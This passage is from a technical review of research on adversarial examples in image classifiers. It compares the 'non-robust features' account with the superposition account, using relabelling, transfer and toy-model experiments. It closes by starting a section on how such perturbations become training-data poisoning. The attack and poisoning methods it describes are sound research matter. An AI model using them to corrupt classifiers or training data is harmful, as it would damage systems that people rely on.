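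The network trained on fixed targets learned from both the visible content and the perturbation, but more from the perturbation. It gave the true label to 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the next label in the list to 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment, using an adversarially trained network to craft the perturbations. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's prediction, so they should add few useful patterns. The new network learned the visible content instead, giving the true label to 5.8% of images and the next label to 65.5%.

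Fixed targets also rule out the possibility that the new model learns only from slight changes to robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" might make a picture slightly more cat-like in a way a person could in principle see. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, so even a push of 0.1 creates a correlation that a new model can learn. With fixed targets, the feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and the same push can't reverse that. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a model on ten robust linear features alone and reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-target images, but only 6.81% with fixed targets.

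The same version of the experiment makes up for a weakness in the definitions. Goh points out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part. If real networks relied on such mixtures, the attack would change only the useless part. A new network trained on fixed targets would then connect the robust part with the wrong class and fail on clean images.

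Goh and Nakkiran, two of the researchers who repeated the experiment, had doubted the result at first. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that both reproduced it and that no invited commentator had tried and failed. Researchers still disagreed about what the new network learns from the perturbations.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five sets of small medical images, with a pixel limit of 4/255. On tissue slides, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not run the fixed-target version, so visible patterns may account for part of these scores.

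They also tested the networks on images altered by blurring, noise, compression and similar changes. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network's score fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, and an adversarially trained network's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. Networks trained only on the perturbations dropped to barely above chance on most of the datasets. The patterns are real in the sense that they predict labels on new images from the same source, but they may not hold for images from another scanner or in another format. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial changes.

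### Transfer between networks that learn the same patterns

This view largely explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features belong to the data, so two networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted this for their weak features, where an attacker who pushes every feature against the label fools any accurate classifier for those data, whichever sample it learned from.

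Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that an architecture that learns well from one network's perturbations should be fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples, because the two should pick up similar non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on clean images. They then attacked normally trained networks of the same five architectures with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The architectures that had learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. Five architectures are a small sample, but the same relationship appeared when an attack counted as a success only if it produced the intended wrong label. Nakkiran's perturbations also fit this pattern, since they rarely transfer and Nakkiran found that new networks cannot learn from them.

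### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case they could solve exactly. Each class is normally distributed, with $x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_*,\Sigma_*)$. The learner estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that make the data most probable, then classifies by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a large weight to any direction in which the data vary little.

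Suppose a classifier has two inputs, the first with mean $2y$ and standard deviation 2, and the second with mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The weights are then 0.5 and 20, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate. But a step of 0.25, almost entirely in the second input, takes the centre of either class to the decision boundary. A step in the first input alone would have to be 10. The second input is a useful non-robust feature because a change that is small in $\ell_2$ distance is large compared with how much the data vary in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when each class varies equally in every direction.

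They also prove that adversarial training learns the same mean but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

The number λ depends on the attacker's budget. The added terms make the narrow direction look wider, which lowers its weight. With λ = 1, the distance from each class centre to the boundary in the example grows from 0.25 to 1.86, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 85%.

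The geometry resembles that of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, but here the narrow direction also helps classify new data, so reducing overfitting would not remove the weakness. However, adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate and fragile one.

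This account also explains part of the argument from scarce data. If robust training discards the non-robust features, each example contains less usable information, so a learner needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

### Other causes that the view allows

Despite their paper's title, Ilyas and colleagues write that their findings leave room for adversarial examples that do not come from useful features, and they cite Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations as one case. In the later reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples. They also deny that the dataset is solely responsible, since some architectures may be unable to learn the fragile patterns in it.

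Later work has tried to measure how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the perturbed images also changed the answers of four copies trained from other random starting weights. They counted an example as a quirk of the attacked network if it hardly changed the copies' outputs. Quirks made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks at very small perturbation budgets, while most attacks at larger budgets exploited shared features. The method treats transfer between networks as a sign that a perturbation uses real patterns, so its results are not independent evidence that real patterns cause transfer.

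Researchers have also narrowed the idea of a non-robust feature. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that only some non-robust features drive a network's adversarial mistakes. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that these features help networks trained on labelled examples but are of little use in other kinds of learning.

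## The view that networks pack in more features than they have room for

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Another explanation, from mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the numbers inside a network represent), is based on how a network stores what it has learned. On this view, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others.

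### Directions that overlap

A layer with $m$ units turns each image into $m$ numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. "Feature" here means any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, whether or not it predicts a label. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$.

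At most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to each other. If small overlaps are acceptable, however, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is using superposition. To read feature $j$, it projects the activations onto $v_j$. If every direction has length 1, the result is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

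The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with $v_j$.

Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, a typical overlap between random directions in 400 dimensions. An ordinary image contains few of these features. If ten are present at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they typically shift the target's reading by about 0.16. The network can remove an error this small with a negative bias and a ReLU, which together set weak readings to zero. An attacker can change all 200 features by 0.1, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the others. The target's reading then moves by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as if the target were present at full strength.

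This is the same sum as in the linear view, with features in place of pixels. The attacker's gain depends on how we measure the change. If no feature may move by more than 0.1, interference lets the attacker shift the target's reading by 1.1 instead of 0.1. In $\ell_2$ distance, however, the 200 changes add up to 1.41, so the attacker would do better to change the target directly by 1.0, which is a smaller change. Attackers also control pixels, not features, so the sum alone doesn't show that a real network can be fooled this way.

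### A toy model with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they could observe the overlaps. Each input lists the strengths of $n$ artificial features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

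$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit directions, an active feature adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can suppress the positive ones. A linear network has no ReLU to remove this interference and never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

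Without superposition, the weights that reconstruct the first feature are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, and an attacker can exploit the small entries. More training data would not remove them, because superposition is the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with $\ell_2$ perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

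"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other good theories explain them without it. In a brief experiment reported in the paper, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition entirely took perturbations 80% as long as the input.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 20 hidden units, to reconstruct 100 equally important features. Sparsity varied across the networks, from inputs containing every feature to inputs in which each feature was present 10% of the time. They then attacked the networks with a little random noise followed by one gradient step, again limiting the change to 10% of the input's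 length. The sparser the features, the more of them the network stored and the more an attack damaged the reconstruction, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this comparison does not isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack. Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks trained at the same sparsity, with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well as their number.

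For a test on photographs, they used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a much longer list of candidate features. Reconstruction should be worse when more features are crowded together. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. This is indirect evidence of less superposition, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not features overlap.

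Gorton and Lewis also counted how many candidate features were active. In the last block of layers, a clean image activated 126 on average and an image attacked with PGD activated 351, 2.8 times as many. In earlier layers the count rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. These increases are consistent with an attack that works through many features at once. However, FGSM, which also fools ordinary networks, hardly raised the count in the last block (128), so a large increase does not seem necessary to fool a network. An autoencoder may also behave erratically on activations unlike those it was trained on.

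The paper concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor" in adversarial examples. Its experiments support this for toy networks. In ResNet18, the researchers changed robustness and looked for a change in superposition, which tests the opposite causal direction. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they acknowledge that they can't tell how much it contributes.

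### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) moved from reconstruction to classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore recompute the right answer after an attack, and they count only attacks that leave it unchanged. A linear network must pass the evidence through $m$ hidden dimensions, where $m < k$.

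If the encoder has weights $W_e$ and the network reads class $c$ along direction $w_c$, the $\ell_2$ perturbation that most raises class $t$ relative to class $s$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The perturbations PGD found matched this direction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD was almost certain to find a similar direction.

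The tests that varied the bottleneck are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. With four classes per dimension, a five-dimensional bottleneck reached 33.5%, so total capacity also matters. Overlap alone was enough to create adversarial examples, without the fragile patterns in the data that Ilyas and colleagues describe, since every input value in this task is real evidence for some class.

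Stevinson and colleagues then added bottlenecks just before the last layer of image classifiers. They measured how an attack changed the score of every class other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives their results for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 2/255.

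| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with predicted changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation showed the same trend in a ResNet-50 and in an MLP-Mixer, a third type of network. The trend also appeared without a built-in bottleneck. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a vision transformer actually used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

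Some of this agreement is unavoidable. When ten class scores depend on only two numbers, an attack cannot raise one score without shifting the others in a pattern largely set by the geometry. The results in the last column are a bigger problem for the view. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes, yet the attack still fooled the network on about 85% of the images it otherwise got right, compared with 80% with two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. It also means that overlap in the last layer shaped the attacks but did not determine whether they succeeded. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not change it directly.

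### Noise-like perturbations and transfer

Superposition offers a simple reason why most perturbations look like noise. According to Gorton and Lewis, an attacker can make a network classify an image as an ostrich by changing many features whose only connection with the ostrich feature is that they overlap it inside the network. The visible patterns of these features have nothing in common, so their sum looks random to a person. The attacker can repeat this at each layer, since errors in one layer become inputs to the next.

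Explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks takes a further step, because two networks could store the same features in different arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues prove that only the angles between feature directions matter. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation works best against both. Features that often occur together interfere more often, so training tends to arrange them to limit that interference. Correlations in the data therefore restrict the possible arrangements.

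They tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three versions of the artificial task. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. When a single cycle linked all the classes, so that neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks settled on almost the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

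The 5% figure distinguishes this account from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute transfer to patterns that both networks learn. Here the networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet their attacks rarely transferred. For image classifiers, the paper reports only how similar the arrangements were between training runs. The similarity was high on CIFAR-10 but disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images. If shared arrangements drive transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks trained from that starting point, which would be worth testing.

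### What adversarial training discards

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests how this view might fit with the one based on patterns in the data. He argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. He used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2, to stand in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities he tested, while the ordinary network dropped no features at the two highest.

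The perfect match is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, which depends mostly on the strong features. This was roughly 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can take. Dropping the weak features also adds little to the network's loss, which is the squared reconstruction error. The experiment has no class labels, so the weak features don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, and Elimadi calls them an approximation.

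If real networks behave in the same way, the two views are partly compatible, because the data contain many fragile patterns and storing them all makes features overlap. But this would weaken the evidence from ResNet18. A robust network would then have less superposition because it had discarded fragile features, even if overlap had never caused a mistake.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as $F=e^{H(p)}$, where $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ is the entropy. If 100 features share the activation equally in a layer of 50 neurons, $F$ is 100, or two features per neuron. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial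 training lowered $F$ when the task was hard for the network's size. On easy tasks with spare capacity, $F$ could rise while the network became more robust.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. A weaker form of the claim could still be true, because $F$ counts features but does not measure how harmfully they overlap, and a robust network might store more features in a safer arrangement.

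Superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make a softmax classifier misclassify inputs, though it has no hidden layer where features could be superposed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to produce them.

The most useful test would reduce overlap throughout a large network without changing the data or the training method, then attack the network. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that less overlap between features in language models makes deliberate changes to a single feature more reliable, but leaves open whether it would also make the models harder to attack. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, again started with adversarial training rather than with reduced overlap. After he adversarially trained GPT-2 Small,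 a language model with 124 million weights, a sparse autoencoder rebuilt its activations with 2.65% less error.

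## Whether a new model can learn from the perturbations alone

The four views disagree most clearly about how well a model will do on clean images if it is trained on perturbed images that carry the attacker's target labels. If perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, the model should do well. If they only push an image into a nearby error, the model learns nothing from them that holds for clean images, so it should do no better than guessing when the targets are random, and worse than guessing when they are fixed. But some versions of the second view predict that the model will do well. In the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues, the perturbation points from one class towards the other, so a new model could learn from it.

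The predictions of the other two views have to be inferred. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, every image aimed at the positive class gets the same perturbation, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and every image aimed at the negative class gets the opposite one. A new classifier can learn that vector, which should also classify clean images fairly well because it has the same signs as weights that do. The linear view therefore predicts success too, to the extent that deep networks resemble linear ones.

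Superposition allows either result. In the earlier example, 200 unrelated features each overlap the target feature by 0.05. If an attacker could change features directly within an $\ell_2$ budget, the best attack would put two-thirds of its squared length into the target itself, and a new model would learn something true from it. If each feature instead had the same limit, nearly all of the change would go into the unrelated features, so the new model would learn something false.

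### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran tried to build perturbations without any useful patterns. An ordinary attack may pick up such patterns along the way. Planes usually have sky behind them, so the gradient that turns a dog into a plane may also make the picture slightly bluer, and blue does predict planes. To avoid this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and used PGD to minimise

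$$L(f, x', t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, the $f_i$ are the other ten networks, $t$ is the target label and $y$ is the true label. The first term falls as $f$'s prediction moves towards $t$. The second rises if the other networks' predictions move away from $y$, so the attack avoids changes that would mislead those networks as well.

Nakkiran then tested the resulting adversarial examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not one of the ten. He counted an attack as transferred only if this network predicted the target label. He also ran the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.5 for $\ell_2$.

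| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Relabelling: clean images given the true label | Relabelling: clean images given the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

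Nearly every image therefore has a perturbation within the usual size limit that fools one network but hardly any others. A model trained on images with such perturbations learns from the visible content instead of the perturbations, and gives most clean images the label after the correct one in the list.

The 2.5% figure alone doesn't prove that these perturbations contain no useful pattern. The second term of the loss also pushes each image further towards its true class. With fixed targets, that class always has the same wrong label, so the push teaches the new model to link the class's features with that label. This could hide a weak pattern for the target. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, where the push has no consistent relation to the label. The new model scored 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. With fixed targets, the scores were 7.8%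 and 33.4%. Perturbations that don't transfer therefore seem to contain almost no useful pattern.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues treat Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. His dataset falls on the trend line from their comparison of five architectures. In one respect his result is stronger evidence than that comparison, because the architectures differ in many ways. Nakkiran changed the attack to prevent transfer, and a new model could then no longer learn from the perturbations.

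Engstrom and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if PGD added only a trace of the target's features, a new network would still learn mostly from the visible content, whereas theirs learned more from the perturbation. In Nakkiran's own PGD run with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the network learned more from the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. He used a smaller network, 10 attack steps instead of 100 and a different budget, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Networks in both set-ups learned something from ordinary perturbations, but not always more than they learned from the visible content.

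Nakkiran also argues that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a fragile function that agrees with it on the data distribution. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by definition. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but it doesn't undermine the experiment, which measures what trained networks learn.

### Leaked cues and copied networks

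Goh uses a leakage test to raise a different doubt, that the new model may be learning from faint traces of robust features. The ten features in the test are linear, so Goh could confirm by calculation that they stay predictive under $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.25. Goh concludes from the linear model's score with random targets that robust features explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy.

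That comparison needs care, because the 88% matches Ilyas and colleagues' score on Restricted ImageNet, while their score on CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used, was 63.3%. Random guessing would also give 10 of the 23.5 points, and a deep network may not use every cue a linear model can find. But robust features from a deep network might reveal more leakage. Goh found no leakage with fixed targets. Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets.

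Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was copying the old one, a process called distillation. He showed that a model can also learn from ordinary images that another network has labelled wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures. They do propose that it copies features, but they argue that those features must work on new images, or the new network would fail on them too. They explain Wallace's result in the same way. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog, and a new model trained on that mistake learns the same association, which is right often enough to help.

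The two sides disagree less here than they appear to. Wallace's experiments show that perturbations are only one way to pass what one network has learned to another. Testing the new model on clean images then shows whether what was learned holds for new pictures.

### A weighted sum of the training images

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) prove that learning from perturbations can work in a network with one hidden layer. They assume two classes and training images that are nearly at right angles to each other. After enough training, such a network has a linear decision boundary, and a perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label.

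A simplified version shows why a second classifier can learn from it. Suppose the first classifier is linear with weights $w=\sum_k y_k x_k$. The attacker adds $\varepsilon\,t_n w/\|w\|$ to image $n$, where the target $t_n$ is +1 or −1. A second classifier built by the same rule from the perturbed images and their target labels has the weights

$$w'=\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n\left(x_n+\varepsilon\,t_n\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n x_n+N\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

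With random targets, the terms of the first sum mostly cancel, so its length grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The perturbations all add up in the direction of the original weights, so their sum grows as $N$. With 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, a typical brightness of 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the first sum has a length of about 6,200 and the second 25,000. The new classifier therefore ends up close to the original, although half its training labels are wrong.

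When every label is flipped, the first sum becomes $-w$. If the classes are equally large, the second classifier points in the right direction only when ε exceeds half the distance between the two class averages. At smaller ε, it learns the visible content, as Nakkiran's networks did. For flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues need the extra assumption that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. So fixed targets are the harder test in theory as well, and success on them supports Ilyas and colleagues' view more than it supports linearity alone.

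A second paper drops most of the assumptions about the data. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), the images can follow any distribution and the perturbation comes from a single gradient step. The network must be so wide that its weights barely move during training. With the simplest loss and a training time $T$, the perturbation of image $n$ then lies in the direction

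$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n$$

The factor Φ gives more weight to training images that resemble $x_n$, and the remainder $\xi_n$ matters less as the number of input values grows. By the paper's main theorems for random targets, the second network agrees with the first on any input far enough from certain decision boundaries, provided that two approximations of the networks give that input the same label.

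The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square is about 9.4 million, before accounting for constants and training time. In experiments on artificial data, though, about 100 hidden units were enough. Depth is the bigger gap between the theorems and practice. Kumano and colleagues point out that in their theorems a perturbation contains only the training images themselves, whereas deep networks also build more abstract features.

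These proofs do not require the labels to be meaningful. In one experiment in the first paper, the researchers trained a network on random noise with random labels, then added perturbations to fresh noise and trained a second network on that. With 10,000 input values and 10,000 perturbed examples, the second network gave 99% of the original inputs their arbitrary labels, though it had not been trained on them. When the fresh noise had no perturbations, the figure was 50%. Perturbations can therefore carry what a network has memorised, so evidence that they also carry patterns that generalise has to come from accuracy on new, correctly labelled images.

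The same paper repeated the relabelling experiment on real images and then on noise, which has no visible content. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Test images | Attack | Photographs or digits, random targets | Photographs or digits, fixed targets | Noise, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_2$ | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
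| Fashion-MNIST | $\ell_2$ | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.7% |

CIFAR-10 networks learned something even from attacks that changed only a few pixels of a photograph, reaching 54.9% accuracy with random targets and 16.8% with fixed ones. But when the perturbations were tested alone, on noise instead of photographs, the networks learned nothing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for a network to learn anything from it that carries over to them.

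### How many attacks use shared patterns

Nakkiran describes non-transferring perturbations as abundant, and his 98.6% success rate supports this, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary attack finds one. Crawford and colleagues measure that using their four copies of the attacked network. An example scores 1 if the attack changes the copies' average output as much as replacing one clean image with another from the target class typically would. It scores near 0 if the average output barely changes, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs".

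For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Crawford and colleagues think PGD favours shared patterns once the budget is large enough because predictive patterns affect the loss most during training, so gradients lead towards them.

All the networks learned from the same training images, so a quirk of those images could be mistaken for a shared pattern. In another test, which did not depend on transfer, Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial examples with the same kinds of small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their true label.

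The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to move the shared patterns stayed at an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that size to 1.61. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' argument that removing bugs would leave other adversarial examples in place.

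### Are these patterns useful for anything else?

A pattern that helps a classifier may be useless to a network trained for another goal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which use images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image alike, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

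They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method, starting from unrelated images. They trained networks on each version, added a linear classifier trained on the same version, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. For the non-robust version, the worst of the four learning methods (the three above and ordinary supervised learning) had a ratio of 0.307, compared with 0.791 for the robust version. For supervised learning alone, the ratios were 0.823 and 0.854. Attacks also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

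Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, rather like a backdoor trigger. That comparison goes too far, since a trigger predicts a label only because someone put it in the training data, while these patterns predict the labels of untouched test photographs. The low ratios also have a simpler explanation. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern when most of the picture shows something else, and the linear classifier can use only what the network represents. Still, the experiment shows that the patterns are useful in a narrower sense than the word "feature" suggests.

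Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many fragile patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained networks only on perturbations, then tested them on images that had been filtered through a robust network and so should contain only robust features. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks trained on perturbations should do no better than chance.

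On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on images from robust filters. With fixed targets, which control for leakage, the scores were 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On nine broad ImageNet classes, they were 22% to 24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. The effect is small, and Crawford and colleagues later found that robustified training images still contain non-robust features, which could explain part of the effect. But if fragile patterns are parts of robust ones, no filter could separate them completely, and some leakage of the kind Goh found would be unavoidable.

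### Which claims survive

Ordinary perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of new photographs. In five sets of fixed-target experiments on CIFAR-10, by Ilyas, Nakkiran, Springer, Kumano and Crawford and their colleagues, new networks trained on images perturbed by ordinary $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored between 21.9% and 51.5%. Errors that carry no information about the classes can't explain those scores. Such errors are still a good explanation for Nakkiran's perturbations and for many successful attacks at very small budgets, so the claim that all adversarial examples are features is also wrong. Linearity is compatible with ordinary perturbations containing predictive patterns, because it describes how small changes add up, while the data determine which changes the network responds to.

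Superposition is harder to judge, because attacks could exploit overlapping features and still add enough evidence for the target class to teach a new network. Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, where every input value is known evidence for some class, would allow a direct test. A researcher could attack networks with bottlenecks of different widths, using the same data and perturbation size, then train a new network without a bottleneck on each set of perturbed inputs and their target labels. If the attacks rely mainly on interference between features, attacks on narrower networks should put more of the perturbation into evidence for unrelated classes, and the new networks trained on them should do worse on clean inputs. If the attacks mainly exploit real patterns, the width should matter little as long as the attacked network stays accurate.

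The same task could also test whether a new network can learn from perturbations that transfer. When the data led separately trained networks to store the classes in almost the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. If a new network could not learn from those perturbations, transfer would no longer be a reliable sign that a perturbation contains patterns useful for clean data.

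## How a test-time perturbation becomes a training-time poison

In the relabelling experiment, a new network trained on images that nearly all seem mislabelled learns to recognise clean images. Nakkiran pointed out in 2019 that this implies a poisoning attack, because an attacker can keep the perturbations and restore the correct labels.

### Renaming the labels

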